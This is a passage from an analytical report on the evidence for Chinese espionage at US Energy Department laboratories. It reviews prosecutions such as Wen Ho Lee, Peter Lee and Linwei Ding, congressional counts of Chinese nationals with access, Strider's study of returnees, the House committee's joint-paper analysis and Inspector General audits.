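The prosecution's case weakened badly in 2000. Defence lawyers revealed that the government had raised the files' security classification only after Lee lost his job. John Richter, a leading weapons expert, testified that 99 per cent of the information was public and that the country's real "crown jewels" were its nuclear test data. The remaining 1 per cent could still be the part that matters, and Richter acknowledged that the codes could help a foreign power with its designs. An FBI agent further weakened the case by admitting that he had wrongly testified that Lee had lied to a colleague. Parker then granted Lee bail, though an appeals court delayed his release.

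Lee pleaded guilty to one count in September 2000. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records that he admitted using an unsecured computer to copy a national defence file onto a tape, and keeping that tape outside the weapons division although he knew this was forbidden. The government dropped the other 58 counts, and Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served.

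At the hearing, Parker asked why the government had argued so strongly that releasing Lee would be dangerous and was now letting him go without restrictions. The prosecutor, George Stamboulidis, replied that Lee had given sworn assurances for the first time and would have to answer questions about the tapes, with severe consequences if he lied. Parker also warned Lee that he was giving up evidence that might have led the court to dismiss every charge. Lee consulted his lawyer and agreed.

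According to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*, Parker then said, "I sincerely apologize to you, Dr. Lee," for the unfair way the executive branch had held him. He blamed senior officials at the Justice and Energy departments. People often quote the apology without the rest of the statement. In the New York Times transcript, *Statement of Judge In Los Alamos Case* (2000), Parker also said that Lee had committed a serious crime and deserved punishment, although he thought the punishment had been harsh.

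The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Criticizes Justice Dept. Over Wen Ho Lee Case* reported that President Clinton found it hard to reconcile the government's two positions. FBI Director Louis Freeh defended the plea as the best way to learn what had happened to the codes (*Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case*). The plea did not fully answer that question. Shortly before it, Lee disclosed that he had made further copies and said he had thrown the tapes away. FBI agents searched a New Mexico landfill for the tapes but reportedly did not find them.

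Lee had also sued the government for leaking information that led the press to portray him as a spy. He settled in 2006 for $1.65 million, of which five news organisations paid $750,000, according to Gerjuoy in *Viewpoint*. By then, an internal Justice Department review had concluded that DOE misled the FBI about Lee in 1995 and that the FBI had spent years investigating "the wrong crime".

The case shows that the laboratory was exposed, since an insider copied weapons codes onto portable tapes between 1993 and 1997 and nobody stopped him. There is no evidence that anyone else received the tapes, so the case does not establish a loss to China. Careless copying is also not strong evidence of spying. John Deutch, a former director of the CIA, kept thousands of pages of classified material on home computers that he used to access the internet, and Clinton pardoned him in 2001.

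The fixation on Lee probably also hindered the search for the real source. Rudman's board criticised investigators for considering only one warhead, one group of suspects and a four-year period. The board's wider criticism of DOE, which it called "dysfunctional", helped persuade Congress to create the NNSA.

### Peter Lee's admission

In a case unrelated to the W88 inquiry, Peter Lee, another Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan, admitted in a plea bargain in December 1997 that he had given classified information to Chinese nuclear scientists during a visit in January 1985. The information concerned his work at Los Alamos on using lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions, and problems the Americans were having with simulated weapons tests.

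He also admitted failing to disclose lectures he gave in China in 1997, when he worked for the company TRW. The lectures covered the use of satellite radar to track submarines, and he revealed some of this information at a Chinese nuclear weapons institute. His lawyer said he was no spy and had wanted to help Chinese scientists and improve his reputation among them. In March 1998, a judge sentenced him to a year in a halfway house.

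Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service, partly because DOE had declassified the laser information in 1993. The Navy also did not want anyone discussing its radar in open court. The declassification makes the loss look smaller than it was, since China received the information in 1985, eight years earlier. Senator Arlen Specter thought the prosecution had been too lenient.

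This case is the best proof among the China cases at the laboratories that an identifiable scientist passed on secrets, because he confessed. However, it would not be listed as espionage in a table of convictions.

### Undeclared ties to China

Later prosecutions were more often for withholding information from the US government than for passing information to China. In May 2019, for example, prosecutors charged Turab Lookman, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for at least 20 years, with three counts of lying about his connection to the Thousand Talents Program, a Chinese recruitment programme. The first alleged lie was on an electronic form in 2017, according to the Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor.

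He pleaded guilty to one count. In June 2018 a Los Alamos counterintelligence officer had asked whether he had been recruited by the programme or had applied to it, and he said no. In fact the programme had recruited and accepted him, and he was to receive money, according to a Justice Department statement published by KRWG, a public radio station in New Mexico. He received five years' probation, during which he could not leave New Mexico, and a $75,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee At Los Alamos National Laboratory Sentenced To Probation*.

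Prosecutors charged Lookman with lying about his involvement in a talent programme, not with passing information to China. DOE had not yet banned participation in such programmes when he lied, so only the lie was a crime. The lie still matters for security because a counterintelligence officer cannot judge the risk from a foreign job without knowing about it, and a scientist who conceals a payment becomes easier to blackmail.

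The case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT and a naturalised American born in China, was much weaker. In January 2021 prosecutors charged him with fraud for omitting Chinese affiliations from an application for a DOE grant, and with failing to report a foreign bank account. They did not accuse him of spying or giving away secrets, and he did not work at a national laboratory. They dropped the charges in January 2022 because they could no longer prove their case. DOE officials had reportedly told them that he had no duty to declare the affiliations, and that the department would have awarded the grant even if he had.

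APA Justice's *Legal Docket by CourtListener* notes that the Justice Department listed Lookman's case under the China Initiative. Chen's case was also part of the initiative. The department began it in November 2018 to combat Chinese economic espionage and ended it in February 2022, after complaints that it had frightened scientists of Chinese descent. The department's public list of cases was incomplete, so journalists at MIT Technology Review compiled their own, which had 77 cases by late 2021. About a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers the theft of trade secrets, and nearly a third concerned research integrity, usually undisclosed Chinese jobs or funding.

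About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. Some of the other cases were still pending, and many people accused of hacking or espionage lived in China, where American prosecutors could not reach them. Defendants in disclosure cases generally lived in the United States and could be tried, so conviction rates are a poor way to compare the types of case.

The outcomes of individual cases are more informative. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aviation secrets. A month later another jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about his ties to China. But a judge had already acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding ties to China from NASA. Nondisclosure can be an offence, as Lookman's case shows, but it is a mistake to count it as theft.

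### What proven theft of AI secrets looks like

The best public example of stolen AI technology comes from Google rather than a national laboratory. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. He began copying files three years later, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

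Prosecutors said that a former Google engineer uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, and they raised the number to more than 1,000 in a later indictment. The files described Google's AI chips, the network equipment that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of the chips work as one supercomputer. In 2023 he founded a company in China, and its documents reportedly included plans to replicate and improve Google's computing platform. He downloaded the files to his own computer shortly before he left Google, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

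In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of such proof. Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but the judge found that this and the other evidence suggested only that he wanted to make money from the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

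The theft convictions stood, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that he was also fined $2,500, while Business Today puts the fine at $25,000. The following month, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

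The evidence against the former Google engineer was strong because it showed which files he copied, when he copied them and what he planned to do with them. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still went on for a year, and a more careful thief would presumably be harder to catch.

The acquittal also shows that whether a case counts as espionage is a poor guide to the damage done. A Chinese company with Google's designs might help the Chinese state considerably, even if the person who brought them only wanted to get rich.

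Prosecutors would find it harder to bring such a case over much of the laboratories' open research. To count as a trade secret, information must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. Google's chip designs qualify, but a year of unpublished results that a laboratory always intended to publish probably would not. A physicist who took those results to Beijing might therefore give a competitor a head start without stealing a trade secret.

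### How much a low count can mean

The number of convictions depends on how many thefts occur, how many of them investigators detect, and how many of the detected cases prosecutors can win. Suppose there have been three convictions. If one theft in ten ends in a conviction, there were about 30 thefts. If one in a hundred does, there were about 300. Nobody knows the real proportion, so the number of convictions cannot show how common theft is.

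Secrecy lowers the number of spy prosecutions because defendants are entitled to see and challenge the evidence, so a trial over stolen secrets may reveal more of them. This gives the government a reason to accept a lesser charge or none, especially when the secrets are valuable. Parker had ordered the government to explain to the jury what Wen Ho Lee had downloaded, and Stamboulidis said the government agreed to the plea partly to avoid such disclosures.

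The publicly known cases also give a distorted picture of who takes information. The suspects in the nuclear cases were Americans with clearances, and the Congressional Research Service noted that foreign visitors were reportedly not the main concern. These cases show that a ban on foreign nationals would miss some of the most dangerous insiders, but not that visitors are harmless. Visitors mostly see unclassified work, which is often legal to pass on. Rudman's board found Chinese intelligence services very good at drawing information out of laboratory staff through seemingly innocent conversation, which would rarely leave anything to prosecute.

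Mistaken prosecutions, by contrast, inflate the figures. A count of indictments instead of convictions includes Chen, and a count of every case connected with China includes people nobody accused of taking anything.

Finding few cases of espionage is more informative when investigators have searched hard. Prosecutors in the China Initiative had more than three years and a strong incentive to find spies, yet many of their academic cases were about paperwork. This is some reason to doubt that easily provable theft was widespread at universities. It is a weaker reason for confidence about the laboratories, where more of the evidence is classified, and very little can be inferred from it about professional spies anywhere.

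Paul Dabbar told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that Chinese employees had stolen the laboratories' inventions and recruited others into what were effectively "spy cells". He cited a report disclosed at the Homeland Security Committee, but he named no defendant or court case in his opening statement. Officials can usually describe an invention in public, unlike a warhead design, so if the thefts happened as he said, someone should be able to identify at least a few.

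## What counts of visitors, recruits and joint papers show

Court cases reveal only the people whom investigators catch. Members of Congress and private researchers have therefore tried to count everyone who might pass on information. They have counted Chinese nationals with access to the laboratories, scientists who left Los Alamos for China, and papers that DOE-supported scientists wrote with Chinese colleagues. Some of the totals run into the thousands, and people often quote them as though every person or paper counted involved a theft.

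### Chinese nationals with access

Most of the published figures come from politicians who want tighter rules. *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia* (Ambrose, 2024) reported a Senate Intelligence Committee count for fiscal year 2023, which ended that September. In January 2026, 12 Republican senators cited a figure for fiscal 2024 in a letter to DOE, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee gave four figures for fiscal 2025 in another letter that June, which Lee's office published (Office of Sen. Mike Lee, 2026). A three-year count from Senator Joni Ernst's office appears in the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). The last figure is from *Containment Breach*, a December 2025 study by the House Select Committee on China, mainly about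 joint papers.

| Period | Figure | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | About 40,000, including over 8,000 from China and Russia | Foreign citizens granted access to premises, information or technology | Ambrose; Washington Free Beacon |
| Fiscal 2024 | 3,200 | Chinese nationals approved for access to sites and projects | MeriTalk |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 1,900 | Short-term visits by Chinese nationals | Office of Sen. Mike Lee |
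| Fiscal 2025 | About 1,300 | Long-term research assignments of Chinese nationals | Office of Sen. Mike Lee |
| Fiscal 2025 | About 2,100 | Chinese nationals in formal employment | Office of Sen. Mike Lee |
| Fiscal 2025 | Over 5,000 | Times that Chinese nationals used user facilities, on site or remotely | Office of Sen. Mike Lee |
| 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | Chinese nationals whom the laboratories employed or hosted | House Select Committee on China |
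| September 2021 to August 2024 | 28,028 | Chinese visitors, or possibly visits | Washington Free Beacon |

The figures of over 8,000 for fiscal 2023 and 3,200 for fiscal 2024 cover different groups, so the real number probably did not fall by that much. The earlier figure includes Russians and covers anyone with access to information or technology, whether or not they visited a site. Ambrose thought many of these people were using the scientific user facilities. The later figure covers only Chinese nationals and may leave out many facility users.

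The four figures for fiscal 2025 add up to about 10,300, but that total can count the same person more than once. The 5,000 is a count of uses, so a chemist who came to Argonne three times for beam time could account for three of them, and an employee may also use a user facility. The other three figures add up to about 5,300, which is best treated as an upper limit on the number of people in those categories. Someone who began the year on a research assignment and then got a job might appear twice, and a frequent visitor might appear several times.

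The short visits and long assignments for fiscal 2025 total 3,200, the same as the number of approvals a year earlier. The earlier figure may have covered those two groups and left out employees, or the match may be a coincidence. The senators did not explain how the two sets of figures relate.

The House Select Committee on China said in one passage that the laboratories "employ or host" the nearly 2,000 people it counted, and in another that all of them work there in person as contractors. Contractors run nearly all the laboratories, so an ordinary staff scientist could count as one. The committee's figure therefore probably covers mostly the same people as the 2,100 employees in the senators' letter, and adding the two figures would count those people twice.

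The Washington Free Beacon described the three-year total both as a number of visitors and, with Russians and Iranians included, as nearly 30,000 trips. The total seems more likely to count trips. The Chinese portion averages about 9,300 a year, more than the Senate committee's figure for Chinese and Russians together might suggest, and repeat visits would explain the difference. The 40,000 foreign citizens in fiscal 2023 are a different group from the nearly 40,000 people of all nationalities who use the Office of Science's user facilities each year.

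How long people stay matters at least as much to exposure as how many there are. Suppose a short visit lasts three days and an employee works 230 days a year. The 1,900 visits would then total 5,700 days at the laboratories, and the 2,100 employees would work 483,000 days. Ending all short visits would barely reduce the combined total.

The figures also don't show what anyone worked on. Lee and Cotton asked DOE how many Chinese nationals had access to export-controlled technology, and whether it had assessed how concentrated they were at particular laboratories. Those numbers would be much more useful. The ban at the NNSA laboratories took effect in April 2025, more than halfway through fiscal 2025, so the figures for that year don't describe the laboratories as they are now.

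### The Los Alamos Club

In 2017 the *South China Morning Post* reported that so many former Los Alamos scientists worked at Chinese universities and institutes that people called them the "Los Alamos Club". The newspaper did not know how many there were. Strider Technologies, which sells intelligence drawn from public sources, later studied what scientists did after leaving the lab. A Strider representative told Federal News Network that the company had expected to find a small club.

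*The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a report by the company Strider, identified at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. On average, fewer than five of them returned each year. Of the 162, 98 had been postdoctoral researchers, 49 visiting scholars and 15 permanent staff.

Strider says it based *Los Alamos to the PRC* on open-source intelligence and its own proprietary analysis. The study cites Chinese university web pages, government notices and a job advertisement, so anyone who reads Chinese can check individual careers. But without the full search method, it is hard to know how many people Strider missed.

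The study's best evidence is on recruitment. At least 90 of the 113 staff and postdoctoral researchers who returned had won places in Chinese government talent programmes, including 59 in the Thousand Talents Program or its youth branch. The main programme offered each recruit about $155,000 personally and at least three times as much for research. Recruitment from Los Alamos into the main and youth programmes peaked between 2013 and 2016, at up to ten people a year. It then appeared to fall, but Chinese sources began removing information about the programme in October 2018, so some of the fall may reflect missing records.

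China also paid for some people to go to Los Alamos. At least ten went through a state scholarship that required them to return to China. In 2017 someone advertised a postdoctoral position at the laboratory's nanotechnology centre under a staff member's name. The Chinese version of the advertisement, unlike the English one, asked for participants in that scholarship programme.

Strider linked returnees to work on hypersonic weapons, warheads that penetrate deep into the earth, drones, jet engines and quieter submarines. At least 15 worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. Chen Shiyi, its president from 2015 to 2020, had spent the 1990s at Los Alamos. Among returnees who worked elsewhere, Strider counted at least 13 who had worked for defence bodies or on research those bodies sponsored. At least seven had ties to the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP),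 which develops and makes China's nuclear weapons.

The House committee later wrote that China had recruited the whole group of more than 160 "to support China's nuclear and weapons development". Strider's own description was much broader, covering "a variety of domestic research and development (R&D) programs", and it documented military work for only some of them. Strider also said it was not suggesting that anyone had broken the law. It said the postdoctoral researchers and visiting scholars had no access to the laboratory's most sensitive research.

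Individual careers show how hard it is to establish a loss from the fact that a scientist once worked at a laboratory. Chen, an expert on turbulence, later directed a Peking University laboratory that helped develop China's hypersonic glide vehicle. He had left Los Alamos about a decade before the university built its first advanced hypersonic wind tunnel, and in between he had been a professor at Johns Hopkins University. He presumably became a better scientist at Los Alamos, but Strider had no way to separate what he learned there from what he learned elsewhere or worked out himself.

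The most suspicious case involves a patent. Zhao Yusheng, a permanent staff member with a high-level security clearance, led an American project in 2004 and 2005 on very hard nose cones for earth-penetrating warheads. Zhao had earlier sponsored He Duanwei, a postdoctoral researcher from China who arrived in 2000. In 2007, after returning to China, He Duanwei filed a national defence patent on similar technology. Strider concluded that He Duanwei had probably used or replicated Los Alamos research.

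That is plausible, but Zhao had written in a Los Alamos journal in 2004 that such materials were promising for high-speed penetration. If a reader in China could get that journal, the basic idea was available without espionage. The article would not have included everything people learn in a laboratory, such as which recipes had failed. An investigator trying to find out whether He Duanwei took protected information would need to compare the patent with the article and with the unpublished work he could have seen.

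Strider also did not say how many Chinese scientists had worked at Los Alamos and stayed in the United States, or how often Chinese scientists who trained at ordinary American universities went on to military research. Without such comparisons, the 162 cases show that China recruited successfully from a weapons laboratory, but not how much it gained by recruiting there rather than elsewhere.

### How Congress counted joint papers

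For *Containment Breach*, the House Select Committee on China searched Dimensions, a research database owned by Digital Science (2025), for papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged DOE funding or support and involved a Chinese institution. The committee also examined Chinese-language web pages, grant records and material from DOE to identify the Chinese partners.

The search found about 4,350 papers. The committee classified about 2,200 of them as work with China's "defense research and industrial base". Its narrower categories are much smaller, and they overlap:

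| Papers acknowledging DOE support | Number | Share of all 4,350 |
|---|---|---|
| With any Chinese partner | About 4,350 | 100% |
| With any partner in the defence research and industrial base | About 2,200 | 51% |
| With the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities that specialise in military research | Over 150 | 3% |
| Also acknowledging the China Scholarship Council, a state body that funds study abroad | Over 100 | 2% |
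| With CAEP or its subsidiaries | At least 24 | 0.6% |

Some secondhand accounts omit these distinctions. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote of "thousands of nuclear-related research projects and papers" (FDD (2025)), although the committee linked only 24 papers to the nuclear weapons complex.

The committee traced the papers to more than 700 awards and contracts worth over $6 billion. That total is not what DOE spent on research with China, because it includes the contracts for running whole laboratories, as a footnote explains. If a physicist at Oak Ridge credits the laboratory's operating contract in a paper, the contract's value goes into the total, even if the research cost $50,000.

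"Support" can mean a full grant or as little as a few hours on an X-ray beam for one of several co-authors. In one of the committee's cases, it was only software.

### How broad the military category is

The committee counted an institution as part of the defence base if it belonged to the Chinese military, the security services or a state-owned arms company. It also counted laboratories that China designates for defence work, two groups of specialised military universities, and 58 universities that China's defence science agency helps to administer.

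The last group makes the definition very broad. It includes Peking University and Tsinghua University, two of China's best, as well as Zhejiang, Xiamen and several other large research universities. These institutions carry out military research, but they also employ thousands of people who don't, and under this definition a paper written with a Tsinghua botanist counts the same as one written with a missile engineer. One of the committee's case studies is a paper on biodiversity and nitrogen pollution by scientists from Cornell University, Peking University and the research institute of a Chinese oil company.

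It is therefore unclear whether 51 per cent is high. If half of all the papers that American scientists write with Chinese colleagues involve these institutions, DOE-supported scientists are choosing partners as other American scientists do. The committee had no comparison group, but its earlier study of the Defense Department offers a rough one. According to the House Select Committee on China's summary page, *The U.S. Department of Energy's Failures in Research Security* (2025), about 800 of some 1,400 papers in that study, or 57 per cent, involved Chinese defence institutions.

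The similar proportions suggest that the definition and the importance of these universities in Chinese science explain much of the result. They don't show that the partnerships are safe, because both departments could be careless. The committee has posted its publication data, so other researchers could compare these papers with ones that other agencies funded in the same fields.

A better measure of exposure would put more weight on the narrower categories. The House Select Committee on China has a much stronger case against the 24 papers written with CAEP, a nuclear weapons developer, than against the 2,200 written with institutions of every kind. CAEP has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, since 1997. DOE-funded scientists have little excuse for not knowing that, although CAEP's subsidiaries are harder to recognise. One of them,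 the Center for High Pressure Science and Technology Advanced Research (HPSTAR), works in English, and its English website does not mention CAEP.

### Laboratory staff and university scientists

Many of the papers in the study came from universities with DOE grants, though many people read the study, whose title refers to DOE, as an account of the laboratories. The university scientists may never have entered a DOE laboratory, and DOE's rules on laboratory access would not have affected their work.

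Some cases do involve laboratory staff. Oak Ridge scientists wrote a 2023 paper on electrical conductivity with co-authors from several institutions, including a research academy of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a military electronics company. Scientists at Berkeley Lab published work on magnetic materials in 2024 with co-authors from an institute that designs flight controls for Chinese fighter aircraft. A Livermore scientist wrote about fuel mixtures with co-authors from a defence laboratory at Beihang University that specialises in aircraft engines. The ban at the NNSA laboratories, which keeps most Chinese citizens out of the buildings, does not stop staff from writing papers with people in China.

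The committee exaggerated at least one case by mistake. It said that a postdoctoral researcher who later joined the Beijing Institute of Technology had worked at one of the three NNSA weapons laboratories, but he had worked at Berkeley Lab, which isn't one of them. His move to a military university is still a fair example of exposure.

Another case concerns a scientist who worked at Brookhaven from 2002 to 2023, collaborated with HPSTAR from at least 2020, and then moved to an institute in Shanghai. In 2024 China gave him its highest award for foreigners. The House Select Committee on China inferred that he had been doing valuable research with Chinese colleagues while still at Brookhaven, which is reasonable, since he had published with them. The committee also inferred that China had probably delayed the award to protect him, which is speculation. After the move he listed both Brookhaven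 and the Shanghai institute on papers, which could mean that he had an undisclosed job or only that he was publishing old work after changing jobs.

A Stanford University professor who also worked at SLAC belongs to both groups. She wrote at least 31 papers with HPSTAR from 2013. Her father founded and ran the institute, and its website listed her with an HPSTAR address. These ties were a serious conflict of interest if she did not disclose them, but the committee did not establish what she had told DOE or identify any protected information she passed on.

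The strongest evidence that China's military benefited concerns an American professor who was not on the laboratories' staff but had worked with DOE laboratories and on DOE-funded research. The committee obtained a document, which it attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about the professor's 12-year partnership with Wuhan University of Technology. According to the document, the partnership helped China develop materials for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment".

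This is stronger evidence than an address on a paper, because a Chinese institution described a military benefit. But institutions sometimes exaggerate when they praise their partners, and the passages the committee published do not show which results came from DOE-funded work. Those results could have come from the professor's general expertise or from the Chinese team.

The evidence in another case is weaker. Chinese news articles described nitrogen research led by a scientist at the Carnegie Institution of Washington as a breakthrough towards new nuclear weapons. The substance, metallic nitrogen, would be a chemical explosive, not a nuclear one, so the articles are unreliable evidence of what he achieved. The committee also could not confirm that he had received a DOE award, although he had published DOE-funded work.

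### The AI and computing cases

Only a few of the case studies involve AI. The most relevant concerns a 2025 paper on using machine learning to study ferroelectrics, materials whose electrical polarity can be reversed by a voltage. Los Alamos supported the research and hosted part of it. The authors included scientists from two of the Seven Sons, and two of them had worked at Los Alamos between 2015 and 2019.

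Those two scientists show how the different counts connect, because they were first foreign researchers at Los Alamos, then scientists at Chinese military universities, and finally co-authors on a Los Alamos paper. A professional relationship that begins inside a laboratory can evidently continue for years after someone loses access. The case doesn't show that they received anything beyond what the paper contains.

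Another 2025 machine learning paper had a co-author from Peng Cheng Laboratory, a Chinese state institution that runs a large AI supercomputer and ranges for practising cyber attacks and defence. Los Alamos paid for some of the research, which modelled light from the gas between stars. The House Select Committee on China argued that the same methods could help China's cyber forces. That is true of so much machine learning that this argument would rule out almost any joint research in the field. The committee's legal objection is more specific. NASA also funded the research, and the Wolf Amendment, a federal law, restricts NASA's bilateral work with China. The committee called a violation possible in some passages of its report and likely in others.

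Researchers from Princeton University, the Chinese companies ByteDance and Baidu, and the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology published a machine learning paper together in 2023. DOE supported the research with a grant, but none of the many machines used for the calculations appears to be at a national laboratory. The case concerns whom DOE's grant holders may work with and is not evidence about access to Frontier or Aurora.

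Several other papers relied on Chinese supercomputers that the Commerce Department had restricted because it believed they were involved in nuclear weapons work. For example, scientists at Michigan State University and Peking University studied nuclear fission on Tianhe-1A, which the same military university developed. Argonne scientists co-wrote another nuclear physics paper that used it.

The committee worried that this exposed American algorithms and data. That could happen if the scientists uploaded unpublished code, since whoever runs a computer can usually copy what is on it. But China supplied the joint project with computing time. To tell whether American work was exposed, the committee would need to know what the users uploaded and whether an American or a Chinese co-author had written it.

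It also accused DOE of letting Chinese defence institutions use DOE's own computers, "directly or indirectly". Some of its examples involve those computers. In one, Ames National Laboratory, in Iowa, used time at Berkeley's computing centre for alloy research with a Chinese university. But a paper's acknowledgements don't show who had an account. An American may have run every calculation and emailed the results to China, which is a different risk from giving a Chinese user an account.

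The closest thing to a loss in the study is a paper with no American authors. In 2025, scientists at CAEP, a Chinese nuclear weapons institute, published research on high-altitude nuclear explosions, a subject of obvious military interest. They acknowledged using software that the Flash Center, at the universities of Chicago and Rochester, had developed partly with money from the NNSA and the Office of Science.

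Even so, the committee did not explain how CAEP obtained the software. If the centre distributes that version to outside scientists, nobody had to steal it, and the question is whether the centre should have released it. If CAEP obtained a restricted version, the centre would have lost software it was meant to protect. It should be fairly easy to tell which happened from the centre's distribution records.

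### DOE's reply and the argument about know-how

DOE did not immediately answer questions about the study, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *China exploits US-funded research on nuclear technology, a congressional report says*. The next day, Jay Tilden testified for the department at a House hearing on research security. Tilden (2025) said DOE recognised the "tangible threat" that someone might divert legitimate research for harmful purposes, and took such concerns extremely seriously. In July 2026, Ison described DOE's policy as a "deliberate and risk-informed balance" between reducing the risks of foreign collaboration and keeping its benefits.

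If the House Select Committee on China paraphrased them fairly, several DOE executives said in private that they wanted Chinese researchers to see how advanced the laboratories were and tell their colleagues at home, who would then give up trying to compete. The committee called this naive, and it was right, because several of the scientists in Strider's study returned to China and led laboratories that contributed to Chinese military research.

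Other defenders of joint research had told the committee that the United States gains as much from it as China does. The committee replied that it knew of no comprehensive study that had interviewed the lead scientists to find out what data, equipment or skills they had gained. This is a good objection, but it also applies to the committee's own view that China gains more.

The committee said that a partnership gives collaborators far more than the published text, because they also see unpublished work and can ask an expert the exact question holding up their own project. It was answering the most obvious objection to counting joint papers, which is that anyone, including a Chinese weapons designer, can download them without a co-author at Oak Ridge.

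This is the study's best argument, and one of its cases fits it well. Zhu Xiaoqing, a Chinese battery researcher, trained at Oak Ridge and the University of Tennessee in 2018 and 2019 on a Chinese state scholarship. He also studied explosion safety with an Oak Ridge scientist and a vehicle institute that belongs to a Chinese arms manufacturer. Someone in that position could learn much that never appears in a journal.

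If know-how is the main concern, though, a count of papers is a crude way to measure how much is shared. A single paper may come from two people who spent a year at the same bench, or from two who never met, one of whom mailed the other a sample. The count would also miss a visitor who learned a valuable technique and published nothing. Know-how also moves in both directions, so an American who works closely with a strong Chinese group should learn something too.

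### What would turn exposure into evidence of loss

The access figures, Strider's study and the joint papers are strong evidence that the laboratories are exposed to espionage. Thousands of Chinese nationals have had access, China has paid former laboratory scientists to return, and some DOE-supported scientists work with institutions that develop Chinese weapons. None of these counts measures how often protected information left the laboratories, and larger counts wouldn't either.

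DOE could show exposure more clearly by using FACTS, its access database, to publish the number of different people from China, how long they stayed, which laboratories they worked at and how many had green cards. Separate figures for green, yellow and red topics on the Risk Matrix would be especially useful, because 50 people on red projects may matter more than 2,000 on green ones.

To show that a laboratory lost a particular piece of information, an investigator would need to show that it was not public, that a particular person had access to it, and that it later turned up in China in a form that independent work did not explain. Dates help a great deal. Coincidence would be a poor explanation if a Chinese patent contained a Los Alamos measurement two years before the laboratory published it, but if the patent came out two years after publication, the inventor may have read the paper.

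Even when nobody can trace a stolen file, researchers could test whether access to DOE laboratories speeds up Chinese research by comparing Chinese groups that hired people from those laboratories with similar groups that hired from European universities. If the groups with DOE recruits advanced faster in the subjects those recruits had worked on, that would be evidence that the recruits brought know-how with them. It wouldn't show that anyone broke a rule, and the groups might have differed from the beginning, because China may send its best scientists to the best laboratories.

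The House Select Committee on China recommended that DOE's counterintelligence office assess the damage by checking whether results from the affected grants had gone into classified or controlled American programmes, and whether China's military had obtained the same advances. This is the right next step, but by recommending it the committee effectively admitted that it had not yet measured the damage.

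Some relevant evidence may be unavailable to the public. The committee said that a federally funded research centre had interviewed laboratory scientists, surveyed sites and written an unclassified report on serious weaknesses in research security. According to the committee, the report also criticised the office of DOE's counterintelligence director at the time, who later classified it.

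## What audits and computer intrusions show

Two watchdogs regularly check whether DOE follows its own security rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, while DOE's Inspector General works inside the department but independently of its managers. Their auditors can read files that most outside researchers cannot, such as access records and employees' disclosure forms. They mostly check whether staff completed a required step, so their findings are evidence that information was at risk, not that anyone stole it.

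### Undisclosed and half-disclosed foreign jobs

DOE's ban on talent recruitment programmes works only if employees report their foreign ties. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) covers 89 disclosures, all that inspectors could gather from 16 of the 17 laboratories for fiscal years 2021 and 2022. Forty-nine of the disclosures lacked some of the ten required details. Laboratories failed to send a quarterly report nine times. The departmental board responsible for reviewing the reports had never done so, and DOE's counterintelligence office did not consistently receive them.

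The rules were also looser for laboratory employees, who do most of the research. Federal employees had to report an activity linked to a country of risk before discussing it with the foreign organisation, but the order set no such deadline for laboratory employees.

DOE accepted the recommendations. It said it would tell the laboratories exactly which details to report, add a yearly signed statement about foreign activities, and delete the idle board from the order. But it objected to the inspectors' warning that national security might suffer, because they had examined only reporting and oversight. It also said its counterintelligence officers had learned the relevant facts in other ways.

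The objection is partly fair, since an incomplete form from someone who admits to a foreign post is a fairly small problem. The people who matter most disclose nothing, so they could not appear in a sample of disclosures. In 2023 the Inspector General's investigators reported that a laboratory employee had given false answers about foreign activities from 2019 to 2021. A signed yearly statement would make such cases easier to prosecute. Turab Lookman's conviction, for example, depended on a direct question and a false answer.

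The same gap can exist for consultants. In May 2026 auditors reported that the Pacific Northwest laboratory did not always obtain conflict-of-interest disclosures from its consultants, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE Inspector General seeks better monitoring of Pacific Northwest Lab consultants* (2026).

### Late checks and a badge that still worked

The detailed figures on foreign visitors come from an older audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Followup on the Department of Energy's Unclassified Foreign Visits and Assignments Program* (2019). Auditors examined 534 visits and research assignments at three laboratories and one headquarters office and found errors or gaps in the FACTS records of 398, or 75 per cent.

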